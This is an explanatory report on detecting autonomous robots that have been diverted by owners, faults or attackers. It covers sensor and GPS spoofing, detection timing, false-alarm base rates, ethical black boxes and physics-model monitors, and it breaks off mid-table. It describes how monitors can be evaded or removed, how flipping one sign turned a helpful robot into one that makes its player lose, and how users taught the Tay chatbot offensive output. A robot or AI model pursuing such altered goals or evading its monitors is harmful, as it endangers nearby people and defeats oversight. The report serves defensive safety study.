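# Can a diverted or repurposed autonomous robot be detected before it causes harm?

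## What a diverted robot is and what catching it in time requires

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do next and moves, without a person steering each movement. CERNA, the French advisory commission on the ethics of computing research, defines robot autonomy as the capacity to operate independently of a human operator or another machine by showing "nontrivial behavior in a complex and changing environment", as summarized by Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017). Self-driving taxis, inspection drones and pavement delivery robots fit that definition. Ordinary factory arms mostly do not, because they follow a completely defined script with little sensory input and no learning (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*).

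A robot that stops doing its job and starts doing something else can injure people because it has mass and motors. The change can be caused by an owner acting deliberately, a broken part, or an outside attacker. People may notice it before anyone gets hurt, and their chance of doing so depends largely on which part of the robot has changed and how many seconds remain.

### The parts of a delivery robot

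Serve Robotics, a San Francisco company, makes a four-wheeled delivery robot with a top speed of about 11 miles an hour, or 4.9 metres a second. More than 2,000 of them carry meals and groceries in American cities such as Los Angeles, Miami and Chicago, according to the December 2026 Reuters article *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*.

The chain begins with the sensors. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) lists lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), cameras, satellite positioning and an inertial measurement unit, which registers acceleration and rotation. The software uses their readings to estimate the robot's position, heading and speed. Every later step in the chain relies on this estimate, so if it is wrong, even a planner that is working correctly will send the robot to the wrong place.

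The planner turns a delivery order into a route, and the route into a path and a speed for the next few metres. On Serve's robot, learned models interpret the scene, the software lowers the speed near blind corners and in crowds, and separate fixed rules keep the robot within defined limits. The controller then converts the path into motor commands. Akowuah and Kong's *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* describes this step as a loop in which the controller reads the sensors and computes a command at the start of each control period, and the motors apply that command until the next period begins.

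Human supervisors watch the robot's deliveries over a remote link and step in when something blocks the way or looks unsafe. Serve Robotics' chief executive, Ali Kashani, says robots generally need such a connection to collect data or handle exceptions (Korosec, *Serve Robotics launches new business to become the AWS for robots*).

Software updates can also change a fleet's behaviour a great deal with the operator's full approval. Reuters reported that the model Serve announced in early December 2026 raised its robots' speed in crowded places by more than 50% and cut human interventions by a third. A monitor (software, hardware or people checking a robot while it operates) trained on the old speeds would keep raising false alarms until it was retrained on the new ones.

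### Three routes to the same movement

A diversion is any change that makes a robot serve a purpose other than its intended one. The intended purpose covers the tasks, places and conditions that the maker or authorised operator has set for the robot. An owner's choice, a fault or an attack can cause a diversion.

A delivery robot that accelerates towards a pedestrian on a busy pavement poses the same danger whatever the cause. Its owner may have set it to drive at people who loiter outside a shop. A failing wheel sensor may be reporting too low a speed, so the controller keeps adding power. Or an attacker may be feeding a false low reading into the same sensor. Akowuah and Kong describe this kind of attack on a car's cruise control, where the car speeds up and the alarm has to come before it hits the vehicle in front.

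In *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Anderson and Shumailov recall a food-delivery robot that suddenly accelerated and began bumping into Shumailov, a computer scientist, near the University of California's Berkeley campus. It kept bumping into him whichever way he tried to avoid it, until he stepped off the pavement. Its screen displayed a smiling face throughout. A pedestrian in that position cannot tell a hostile command from a broken sensor, or even whether the robot has been diverted, since a robot with a badly written avoidance routine could behave the same way while working as its maker built it.

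How easily a diversion can be detected depends a good deal on its cause. A fault often produces conflicting readings, such as different speeds from the wheels and the satellite receiver. An attack may leave every part in working order. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article paid for by the security company VicOne, points out that the camera, model and controller can all keep working while the robot acts on manipulated input. The argument is sound, though VicOne has an interest in it because it sells monitoring. An owner's decision to repurpose a robot, in the extreme case by fixing weapons to a civilian drone, is even harder to detect, because the owner is entitled to give the robot commands and may well control the monitor too.

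### Where the evidence appears, and to whom

A diversion can leave traces in five places, and different people have access to each.

| Place | What a diversion can leave there | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speeds, turns or positions that do not fit the commands (a model of the robot supplies the prediction, and the gap is the residual) | Monitoring software on the robot; the operator, if the robot transmits its sensor data |
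| Software | An altered program, model or setting | The maker or operator, if the robot supports attestation, a cryptographic report of which software it is running |
| Commands and plans | An order from an unknown account, a destination off the route, a plan that breaks a written rule | The operator; checking software between planner and controller; the maker, if commands pass through its servers |
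| Outside observation | A robot in the wrong place or behaving oddly | Bystanders, police, other road users, air-traffic and air-defence staff |
| Records | Logs of sensor readings, commands, updates and interventions | The operator and the maker; investigators and regulators, once they obtain them |

The robot whose owner has set it to drive at loiterers would pass a check on its motion, because it moves exactly as commanded. It might also pass a software check if the owner changed only a destination or a permitted setting. The evidence would then be in the robot's plan, which the owner can read but a stranger can't, and in its behavior on the pavement, which a stranger can see but the owner can't.

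Bystanders are often best placed to see a robot misbehaving but have the least means of reporting it. Anderson and Shumailov imagine someone who sees "Starship robot 117" behaving badly and wants to warn others, which requires the number to be visible on the machine. They would prefer the complaint to go through a channel that the robot's owner does not control. In January 2021, the United States moved towards making drones identifiable with a rule that gave new aircraft 18 months to begin broadcasting their position and existing ones 30 months.

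People indoors may be no better able to notice a diversion. CERNA distinguishes the operator, a professional with some knowledge of how the robot works, from the user, who has no special knowledge of it. A user at home can live with a diverted robot for some time without knowing what its normal settings were. Records would help, and Grinbaum and colleagues ask researchers to build tracing tools at the design stage for explaining a robot's behaviour to experts, operators and users. But somebody has to read a log for it to serve as a warning, and for most fast diversions that happens after the injury.

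### The timing condition

Detection delay is the time from the start of a diversion to the alarm. Time to harm runs from the same start to the first injury or damage. To prevent the harm, a monitor has to satisfy a simple inequality:

detection delay + response time < time to harm

Response time is the total time after the alarm for the signal to arrive, for a person to react if one has to act, and for the robot to brake, turn or land.

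Serve's robot brakes at about 0.5 g, which Streeter describes as roughly the rate at which pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles slow down. At that rate, stopping from top speed takes one second and 2.5 metres. If a diversion begins when the robot is at top speed and 5 metres from a pedestrian, it has to start braking within the first 2.5 metres to stop in time. It covers that distance in about half a second, which is all the time available for detection.

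Measured delays fall on both sides of that line. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017), an early experiment, reported average delays of 0.35 seconds for attacks on sensors and 0.61 seconds for attacks on actuators, the parts that produce movement. Its robots were not delivery robots, so these figures give only a sense of scale. With a delay of 0.35 seconds, Serve's robot would stop about 80 centimetres short of the pedestrian, but with 0.61 seconds it would hit the pedestrian at about 2 metres a second. Most of the delay in the experiment was deliberate, because the detector waited for a deviation to persist over several readings before raising an alarm.

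No remote supervisor can respond within half a second. By Streeter's figures, people typically take up to a second to respond when they are paying attention and up to two seconds when distracted, and in two seconds the robot covers almost 10 metres. Anderson and Shumailov consider human safety drivers too slow to react even inside the vehicle, let alone in a call centre hundreds of miles away. When one of Serve's robots detects an impact, it alerts a supervisor, who reviews the event and can pass it to an incident team. That may prevent a second injury, but it comes too late to prevent any injury from the impact itself. Supervisors are much more useful against slow diversions. If a robot leaves its route at walking pace and heads for a motorway 300 metres away, its operator has about three and a half minutes to intervene.

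A detector can correctly identify an attack but raise the alarm too late for a safe recovery. In *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xu, Chen and colleagues ran a small four-wheeled vehicle round a circular track at 0.3 metres a second and falsified the readings of its inertial sensor. A well-tuned conventional detector raised the alarm while the vehicle was still on the track, but the vehicle hit an obstacle during its recovery. Their own detector keeps calculating whether a safe recovery is still possible, and becomes more sensitive as that margin shrinks. Under the same attack, it raised the alarm earlier and the vehicle recovered. In simulations of a vehicle convoy, a lane-keeping car and an aircraft, two conventional detectors let the required margin lapse before the alarm in 37 to 95 runs out of 100, depending on the case, while the new detector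 did so in none.

A more sensitive detector raises more false alarms. Akowuah and Kong point out that a detector that raised an alarm in every control period would have the shortest possible delay but would be unusable. *OT-DETECT* (2026) derives the same trade-off mathematically for a newer method, in which a higher alarm threshold gives better control of false alarms but weaker guarantees on delay and missed attacks. Akowuah and Kong propose increasing sensitivity as the robot gets closer to danger, which is also the idea behind the detector on the circular track. This approach helps only while the robot still has some safety margin. When Xu and colleagues quadrupled the noise in the convoy simulation and halved the width of the region to which the vehicles had to return, the false positive figure rose from zero to 53.1.

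Designers can also calculate how long a system can stay under attack before it leaves its safe limits, which tells them how much time they have to respond. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) does this for a process with four tanks, assuming an attacker who keeps each falsification too small for the detector to register. For a delivery robot, the available time can shrink at any moment, for example when a pedestrian steps out of a doorway.

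### Somewhere safe to go

The alarm has to lead to a safe state, the condition that a robot should enter when something goes wrong. A delivery robot can usually just stand still on the pavement. But standing still is a hazard halfway across a road, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. Some countries require an autonomous vehicle to have a safety kernel that slows it down and stops it without changing lane. Anderson and Shumailov call this a lot harder than it looks, because vehicles going through roadworks often lose track of which lane they are in. An attack on the sensors makes it harder still, because the robot needs to know where it is to reach safety, and some of the readings it would use to work that out are false.

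Stopping a robot can also cause harm. Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* notes that abrupt full stops can damage equipment and create production bottlenecks. An attacker may want these effects. Anderson and Shumailov use the term "stress jamming" for an attack that floods a place with misleading inputs so that every robot there falls back to a degraded mode. They also worry that a hostile state could block a country's streets with immobilised robotaxis. If outsiders can easily trigger a fleet's safe state, they can use it to disable the fleet.

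### False alarms in a large fleet

Real diversions are rare, so even an accurate detector's alarms can be mostly false. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains this problem for computer networks. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives among the sick. Similarly, if a network has 100 false alarms and two real intrusions a day, only about 2% of its alarms are true.

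Suppose a fleet has 10,000 delivery robots, each running ten hours a day, and the monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours of operation. That is a good rate for a single robot, which would have one false alarm every 100 working days. But the whole fleet runs 100,000 hours a day, so it produces 100 false alarms a day, or about 3,000 a month. If one real diversion occurs each month and the monitor catches it, about one alarm in 3,000 is real.

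A smaller fleet would have the same ratio of false alarms to true ones if diversions were equally rare per hour of operation. One diversion a month in this fleet is one per 3 million hours. To raise only one false alarm for each true one, the monitor would have to average 3 million hours between false alarms, which is more than 800 years for a single robot working ten hours a day.

Automatic stops can still be practical at these rates. Each robot halts for no reason once in 100 days, and if the halt lasts a minute and endangers nobody, an operator can accept it in exchange for a fast response. Automatic stops are harder to justify for a fleet of drones whose safe state is an emergency landing in a city, because a hundred needless landings a day could easily hurt more people than one diversion a month.

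Human reviewers may also stop trusting the alarms. At five minutes each, one person could review 100 alarms in a little over eight hours, but would dismiss about 3,000 for each one that mattered. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships, Axelsson thought most people would lose faith in a device once half of its alarms were false. Attackers can exploit this, because staff who are used to false alarms respond slackly to a real one.

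*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting is often acceptable on an office network, but a robot 5 metres from a pedestrian has to stop first, and a person can decide afterwards whether it may carry on. A second, independent source of evidence makes the reviewer's task much easier. If a check on the robot's software wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in 100, the month's 3,000 false alarms would fall to 30. The timing of alarms also helps. The fleet's false alarms average ten an hour over a ten-hour day, so 50 alarms within a minute would point to a common cause such as a bad update, an attack or a snowstorm.

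Companies have a commercial incentive to limit the number of reviewers. Rajesh Radhakrishan, Serve's vice-president for autonomy, told Reuters that a robot that can do more by itself is more efficient and makes deliveries more profitable.

### A purpose to compare against

Every monitor compares the robot's behaviour with some standard, and Axelsson describes two ways to supply one. Signature detection uses a list of known bad behaviour and misses anything not on the list. Anomaly detection uses a learned model of normal behaviour, which a patient attacker can gradually retrain until the abuse counts as normal. A diversion is a departure from the robot's intended purpose, and neither standard includes that purpose, so somebody has to state it.

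A factory arm's program already specifies every movement the arm should make. Software can compare the arm's position with the program at each step, and engineers can add fixed limits. *Context (WHEN)*, a page of guidelines for monitoring robot software, includes an example rule that the effort at a joint must never exceed 5.0. Another example rule prohibits a gun turret on an autonomous vehicle from turning past a set angle, beyond which it would aim at itself. A computer can check either rule against a single reading.

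A delivery robot's purpose is less specific but can still be written down. Serve restricts its robots to an operational design domain, the environments in which it has designed and validated them to work, and each trip has a destination and a route. A robot on a motorway is plainly outside those limits, but a monitor that checks only place and speed would raise no alarm if a robot stayed within them while carrying something harmful to the right address.

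The difficulty becomes severe with a general-purpose humanoid. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary* (2026), a paper on robots that run on large general-purpose AI models, distinguishes action safety (physical limits), decision safety (whether an action suits its context) and human-centred safety (people's intentions and norms). A humanoid that carries a kitchen knife across a room at moderate speed breaks no physical limit, and whether it has been diverted depends on who asked for the knife and why. The paper argues that checks fixed in advance are insufficient where tasks and expectations are open-ended, and proposes separate layers for monitoring and intervention throughout the robot's software. Those layers would still need some account of what the people around the robot want.

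Buyers do not have to state a purpose for their robot. Kolhar (2026) writes in *We know how to build smarter robots* that a humanoid costs $14,000 and comes without a reviewed safety certification or a standard test protocol. Grinbaum and colleagues advise designers to decide at the outset who a robot is for and in what areas people can use it. For a machine sold to do any chore in any home, the answers would be so broad that almost no use would depart from them. An owner can narrow the purpose chore by chore, so that a monitor can check for departures caused by faults or outside attackers. But the owner can also rewrite the purpose to fit a diversion, unless the maker or another party holds a version the owner cannot change.

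## An ethical robot changed into a competitive and an aggressive one

Changing a robot's purpose can take less than one line of code. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst (University of Cincinnati) and Alan Winfield (Bristol Robotics Laboratory) built a robot that helps a player win a guessing game. One small change made it compete with the player, and another made it cause the player to lose. In a 2016 Robohub article, also titled *The dark side of ethical robots*, Winfield recalls a BBC interviewer asking in 2014 whether someone who can make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. The answer was obviously yes, but Winfield did not yet realise how easy it would be.

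### How the robot chooses an action

The experiments imitate the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and the player bets on where it is. Two circles on the floor of a small arena replaced the cups. A red Nao robot, a humanoid 60 centimetres tall, stood in for the human player, and a blue one was the assistant. In each trial one circle was correct, and only the assistant had the information about which one.

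A program called the Ethical Layer supervised the assistant's ordinary controller. It ran about once a second and could override what the robot was doing. Overhead cameras tracked both robots. In each cycle, the layer listed five possible actions: stand still, walk to the left or right circle, or point to the left or right circle.

It then predicted how each action would end. It inferred the player's goal from the direction of travel and extended both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both robots would stop there, since both had obstacle avoidance. If the assistant pointed to a circle, it predicted that the player would go to that circle.

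Lastly, the layer scored each predicted ending with this formula:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the player's final distance from the wrong circle, in metres. The score rises from about 0.08 for a player on the wrong circle to almost 1 for a player a metre away from it. The layer calculated a second score in the same way from the assistant's final position. It then combined the two scores into a total and imposed the action with the highest total if the best and worst totals differed by more than 0.2.

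The three experiments differed only in the line that computes the total.

| Version | Total score | Player heads for the correct circle | Player heads for the wrong circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's score | Assistant does nothing and the player wins | Assistant points to the correct circle; the player switches and wins |
| Competitive | The assistant's own score | Assistant walks to the correct circle and blocks the player | Assistant walks to the correct circle; the player carries on and loses |
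| Aggressive | The player's score with a minus sign | Assistant points to the wrong circle; the player switches and loses | Assistant does nothing and the player loses |

The minus sign works because the layer still selects the action with the highest score. When the player is walking towards the correct circle, standing still now scores about −1 and pointing to the wrong circle scores −0.08, so the assistant points to the wrong circle. Unlike the competitive version, which ignores the player's interests altogether, the aggressive version depends on predicting them accurately.

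Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming need the same predictions. Their demonstration is very small, and they plot three repetitions of each situation. Their player was a robot that always followed the assistant's pointing, whereas a person would probably stop following it after losing twice.

### Where the alteration would show

The experiments did not include a monitor, but they give a good idea of what one would have to examine. Checking motion would reveal very little, since the altered assistant still moves as commanded. A monitor trained on the ethical assistant's usual behavior might detect the competitive version, which walks to a circle in every trial while the ethical one stays put. The aggressive version only points or stands still, as the ethical one does, and if players set off at random, it points just as often. However, it points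 when the player was about to win.

Each command also looks normal on its own, since pointing left is permitted in all three versions. To find the fault, a checker would need the correct answer and the predicted outcomes. A second program that recalculated the player's score could detect that the assistant had chosen an action that scored 0.08 when another scored nearly 1, and could block the command before the arm moved. That program would need its own copy of the original scoring rule, stored out of the attacker's reach.

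Such a check is still needed even if a mathematical proof was completed before the robot went into service. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports a formal verification that a model of a similar decision program selects actions that keep people out of harm's way whenever it can. The proof covers the program only as the researchers checked it, so it no longer applies once someone inserts a minus sign.

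The best evidence of the change is in the robot's software. Changing even one character of a program file alters its cryptographic fingerprint, so attestation, which checks that fingerprint, could expose the change before the robot next met a player. That could leave hours or days to detect it, whereas a check on the robot's commands has about a second. But the robot would still pass attestation if the check left out the file holding the scoring rule, or if the manufacturer had approved the change.

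Someone watching the game would see a robot pointing to a circle, as it should. The player learns that the advice was bad only by losing, so detection comes no earlier than the harm. A robot's failure to help is also weak evidence of tampering. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) describes an unaltered ethical robot that had to keep two others out of a danger zone. It could change its decision every half second and often dithered between them. In the first run it could easily have reached one of them, but both entered the zone.

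### What the authors concluded

Vanderelst and Winfield consider three ways in which such a change could reach real robots. A manufacturer might build in subtle unethical behaviour to exploit vulnerable customers, which they compare to the Volkswagen diesel scandal of 2015. They see no technical remedy for this, although compliance with ethical standards and the fear of exposure would discourage it. A user or support engineer might also choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose, which the manufacturer could prevent by making the ethical rules impossible to adjust. Finally, hackers could change the rules across an entire fleet of driverless cars, which Vanderelst and Winfield consider the most serious risk.

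Vanderelst and Winfield suggest protecting the ethical rules from hackers by encrypting them or having the robot confirm them with a secure server. They expect neither to stop a determined attacker, who might steal the keys. The preprint and the published version, both titled *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, propose different responses to a failed confirmation. In the preprint (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), a failure disables the whole robot. In the published version, it disables only the ethical rules, and the robot carries on without them. Both options protect a player from bad advice. But if someone relies on the robot to keep them from falling, both remove that protection, and an attacker might only need to cut the connection to the server to trigger this.

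Both versions conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that regulation and legislation are needed. The preprint still advocates ethical robots, but the published paper ends by doubting whether robots in safety-critical work should make ethical decisions at all, even with strong governance. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield describes this as a change of mind over two years. In July 2025, Winfield wrote that no ethical robots existed in the real world, so the question was still about future products.

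The experiments provide limited support for the claim about engineering, because the researchers changed their own unprotected program and did not test encryption, attestation or an independent checker. They argue against these defences on the general ground that attackers can steal keys, which is also true for banks and telephones. No regulator can step in between two cycles of a program that runs once a second, so regulators have to act earlier, for instance by requiring manufacturers to install checks and by giving outsiders a way to inspect them.

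### Is an ethical robot more dangerous than any other?

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicit ethics makes a robot "uniquely vulnerable", because a few rules govern its behaviour and an attacker needs to change only those. They think turning an ordinary driverless car into a weapon would be much harder. But they did not try to alter a comparable robot without ethical rules, so their experiments cannot show that the ethical one is easier to alter.

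Changing a sign in the score can reverse the behaviour of any program that chooses actions by maximising that score, so this weakness is probably not limited to ethical robots. Suppose a delivery robot's planner scores possible paths and subtracts points for passing close to pedestrians. If it added those points instead, the robot would steer towards pedestrians, yet few people would describe the original planner as an ethical robot.

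The assistant's ability to predict people made the aggressive version effective. Its layer already contained the assumption that the player would follow a pointing arm, which an attacker would otherwise have had to work out and program. Ethical robots need a lot of this knowledge, but so does a car that has to anticipate whether a pedestrian will step into the road, regardless of its designers' views on ethics. The experiments therefore support the broader and less surprising conclusion that a robot able to predict and influence people becomes dangerous when someone gives it a bad goal.

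An ethical layer can also protect against diversion. If an attacker changed a robot's destination but left the layer intact, the layer would still predict the harm and override the action, so the attacker would have to alter both. Vanderelst and Winfield do not weigh this benefit against the added risk.

Winfield restated the argument in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, a joint reply to two philosophers who oppose building moral machines. Winfield accepts that any robot can be hacked, but says that ethical rules written in a few lines are a single point of vulnerability with unusually dangerous consequences. Two co-authors are less worried about misuse in general, though neither is responding to the experiments. Erica Neely points out that almost any object can be misused and thinks it unreasonable to expect robots to be an exception.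 Adam Poulsen does not think possible misuse justifies stopping research.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, answer the same two philosophers and argue that some robots cannot avoid moral choices. A toaster only needs to be safe, but a self-driving car that must hit either one person or several has no time to consult a human. Making the car safer would make such cases rarer but would not eliminate them. If Formosa and Ryan are right, manufacturers of some robots cannot leave out ethical rules and will have to protect them.

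Attackers can sometimes change a system's behavior without changing its code. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversation. Users taught it to make offensive statements, and Microsoft took it offline 16 hours after launch. A similar attack on a robot that learns from its owner would leave the program's fingerprint intact. The fingerprint of its learned parameters would change, but legitimate learning would change it too.

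### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) propose that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, continuously storing sensor readings and internal status data. They want investigators to be able to establish how and why a robot caused an accident, and who is accountable. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) adds motor commands, joint positions and the software's high-level decisions to the data recorded. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard that covers near misses as well as accidents.

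In a case like the shell game, a log of only the total score of each action would show nothing wrong, because the aggressive assistant always chose the action with the highest total. An investigator would also need the correct answer and the player's predicted position to recalculate the player's score and find the reversal. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* therefore recommends recording the internal states of the ethical program in the moments before an accident. It leaves open how often to record, how long a period to cover and how to protect privacy.

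The recorder should also be separate from the software it records, or an attacker who changes the software can also falsify the record. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a black box with its own power supply that monitors the robot's data traffic without interfering with it. In one project, the plan was to copy the data to a central server after the robot had finished its mission and returned to its charging station, so nobody reading that server could stop a diversion during the mission.

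CERNA's recommendation of traceability has a similar purpose. Grinbaum and colleagues write that a robot's behaviour must be traced to analyse malfunctions and to settle liability after damage, injury or loss. The commission addresses researchers and engineers, so this is advice on design and places no duty on a robot's owner. CERNA also recommends that operators should never believe a robot is in one state when it is in another, which comes closer to detection. Meeting this recommendation would require a display that operators can trust while the robot is working.

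A recorder alone therefore cannot prevent the first accident, but it can help prevent the next one if investigators use its data to find the cause and the operator corrects the rest of the fleet. Its data could also prevent the first accident if a program read them as they arrived and was authorized to stop the robot, but the recorder would then be part of a monitor.

Recent work mostly focuses on explaining accidents after they happen. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered frame. Volunteer investigators interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and compared their accounts with the black box data. In February 2025, Winfield and Pericle Salvini presented their work on accident investigation at a Paris conference that called for mandatory incident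 reporting.

*AUDITA* (2026) extends the idea to systems in which several autonomous agents act for different parties. It presents its certified record as a successor to the ethical black box and uses it to work out how much each party contributed to an accident. The same record can support a blame-free investigation or a claim for compensation. *AUDITA* uses its ledger to attribute causes after an incident, and contrasts this with research on robot swarms that uses shared digital ledgers to neutralise harmful robots during operation.

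Research on explaining robot behaviour may be more useful for detection. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) explains how vehicles interact using learned estimates of each vehicle's goals. In the shell game, such a method could show, without access to the assistant's code, that the assistant acts as if its goal were to make the player lose. However, the method would first need data from several games, and the player would lose each of them.

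## Monitors that compare a robot's motion with a model of its physics

A drone's weight and motor strength make its response to a command fairly predictable. When its software commands a roll of 10 degrees, a monitor with a model of the drone can calculate how the angle should change over time, compare that with the sensor readings many times a second and raise an alarm when the two disagree, all without having been given examples of attacks.

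Choi, Lee and colleagues built a monitor of this kind at Purdue University for drones and small ground vehicles, and described it in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (2018). They call the relationships in the model "control invariants" because they hold as long as the vehicle follows its controller and the laws of physics. Control engineers had long fitted such models for other purposes. Later monitors follow the same basic steps but use a different model or take their readings from a different source.

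The main example is a drone whose gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation, falsely reports that the drone is tilting. The controller tries to correct the tilt and tips the drone over. A software check would find nothing wrong, because every instruction runs as its programmers intended.

### Fitting the model

Choi and colleagues start with a template, a set of equations with unknown coefficients. One part describes the vehicle. For a drone with four rotors, Newton's laws relate acceleration to thrust, gravity and air resistance, and the equations have the same form for every such drone. The other part describes the controller as a textbook design that makes corrections based on the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Real controllers are more complicated, but this design approximates them closely enough to reveal large disturbances.

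The coefficients depend on each vehicle's weight, shape and settings. To find them, the researchers sent each vehicle on ordinary missions and recorded the navigation software's commands and the vehicle's responses. A standard program then took less than a minute per vehicle to find the coefficients that best fit the recordings. The researchers used 20 missions per vehicle, although the model of one drone, the IRIS+, stopped improving after about five.

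The result is a pair of equations:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k)

Here u is the target, such as the roll angle that the navigation software requests, and y is the angle the sensors should report. The internal state x is a short list of numbers that carries forward the effects of recent movement. A, B, C and D contain the fitted coefficients.

For the roll of the IRIS+, x has three numbers. If the target jumps from 0 to 10 degrees, the published coefficients predict a roll of 0.05 degrees after one step and 0.09 after two. The predicted roll eventually settles at about 10.4 degrees, slightly past the target. Because the model is an approximation, the monitor has to tolerate small differences between the predicted and measured roll.

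A fitted model works only for one vehicle running one control program. When Choi and colleagues applied a model of the IRIS+ drone fitted under one program to the same drone running another, the errors were substantial. An operator would therefore have to refit the model after any update that changed the controller. Changes in weight cause the same problem. Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a separate model for each of several known loads. This would suit a drone that always carries the same camera better than a delivery robot that carries a different order on every trip.

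### From prediction to alarm

In each cycle of the control program, the monitor calculates the expected reading and subtracts it from the actual one to get the residual. It squares the residual, adds it to a running total and divides the total by the number of readings so far. If this average exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. At the end of a fixed period, called the window, it resets the total to zero and starts again.

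Within a window, the monitor calculates each prediction from its previous prediction, not from the latest sensor reading. Otherwise a false reading would become the starting point for the next prediction, and much of the disagreement between the predictions and the readings would disappear. The model's small errors build up over the window, so the monitor resets the model to the vehicle's measured state at the start of each new window.

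The researchers set the window length by comparing the model with the vehicle on the training missions. The model may complete a turn slightly later than the real drone, so the window has to be as long as the largest such lag. They then set the threshold at the largest average squared error in any window of normal operation. For the IRIS+, the window was 2.6 seconds and the threshold for roll was 91, which corresponds to a constant disagreement of about 9.5 degrees.

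The monitor can raise an alarm long before the window ends. If a roll reading becomes wrong by 30 degrees one second into a window, each reading adds 900 to the total, and the average passes the threshold of 91 about 0.11 seconds later. Because the errors are squared, the monitor responds quickly to large ones, while a brief wobble of 3 degrees adds only 9 per reading.

Choi and colleagues added their monitor without the manufacturers' source code. They found the main control loop by looking for a function that ran at regular intervals, identified where the vehicle's state was stored in memory, and inserted the monitor into the loop. It slowed the control program by less than 2.3%, so the extra computation is not a serious obstacle even on a small drone.

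### What the tests found

The researchers tested 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, including drones with four and six rotors and wheeled rovers. Four of the vehicles were real and the rest were simulated. The attacks falsified sensor readings, replaced the signals to the motors or corrupted the controller's settings. The researchers carried out the attacks by adding code to the vehicles' software because they lacked the equipment to interfere with the hardware from outside.

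Each combination completed 20 new missions without an attack, and the monitor raised no false alarms. It then detected every attack in another 20 missions, after an average of 0.2 seconds. The delays in individual demonstrations on two real vehicles varied with how quickly the attack affected the motion:

| Vehicle | Attack | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS+ drone | False inertial sensor readings | 0.1 s |
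| IRIS+ drone | One motor signal replaced by a constant | 0.1 s |
| IRIS+ drone | Controller setting changed sixfold | 1.1 s |
| Erle rover | False steering signal | 0.1 s |
| Erle rover | Satellite-navigation spoofing | 0.6 s |

Satellite-navigation spoofing means sending false signals so that a receiver computes a wrong position or time. This danger also arises with the Ukrainian strike drones that strayed into the Baltic states in 2026. The changed controller setting took longest to detect because the drone first flew in a circle and only gradually lost its balance.

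These delays are short enough to be useful, but the tests did not show that the vehicle could be saved. The drone flew at about 2 metres, and an object dropped from that height hits the ground in 0.64 seconds. An alarm after 0.1 seconds would leave about half a second to regain control. The drone crashed in the demonstrations with false sensor readings and a false motor signal. Choi and colleagues mention parachutes and backup controllers as possible responses but do not study them.

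The perfect detection rate also depends on the size of the attacks. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the roll reading with random values from ranges that extended at least 36 degrees in either direction. The monitor missed attacks only when they raised the threshold far above the value they had chosen. This is good evidence that the monitor catches crude interference quickly, but much weaker evidence that it catches small errors.

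The 220 normal missions produced no false alarms, but even if they all count as one sample, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 70 missions. In a large fleet, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the rare true ones. Weather could raise the rate further. In a test with a sharp turn, the error stayed small in winds of up to 25 metres a second, which is storm force, but rose significantly at 30. Choi and colleagues accept that conditions absent from the training missions may cause false alarms.

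The monitor runs inside the control program, where the researchers assume an attacker cannot reach it. An intruder who could rewrite that program could remove the monitor, and so could an owner with full access to the robot.

### Choosing a threshold

A common alternative to averaging over a window is the cumulative-sum rule:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

The term |r(k)| is the size of the latest residual, and b is an allowance for normal error. Each reading adds |r(k)| − b to the running score S, so the score drops when the residual is smaller than b. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long period of good readings does not delay a later alarm. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

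Suppose a delivery robot takes ten position readings a second, with an allowance of 0.5 metres and a threshold of 10 metres. A sensor error then produces a steady residual of 1.5 metres. Each reading adds 1 metre to the score, which reaches 10 metres after ten readings and exceeds the threshold on the eleventh. The alarm comes after 1.1 seconds, when a robot moving at 5 metres a second has travelled 5.5 metres. Braking at 0.5 g adds about 2.5 metres, so the robot stops roughly 8 metres from where it was when the error began.

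A lower threshold shortens that distance but makes the monitor less tolerant of temporary disturbances:

| Threshold | Delay | Distance before the alarm | Longest 1.5-metre disturbance without an alarm |
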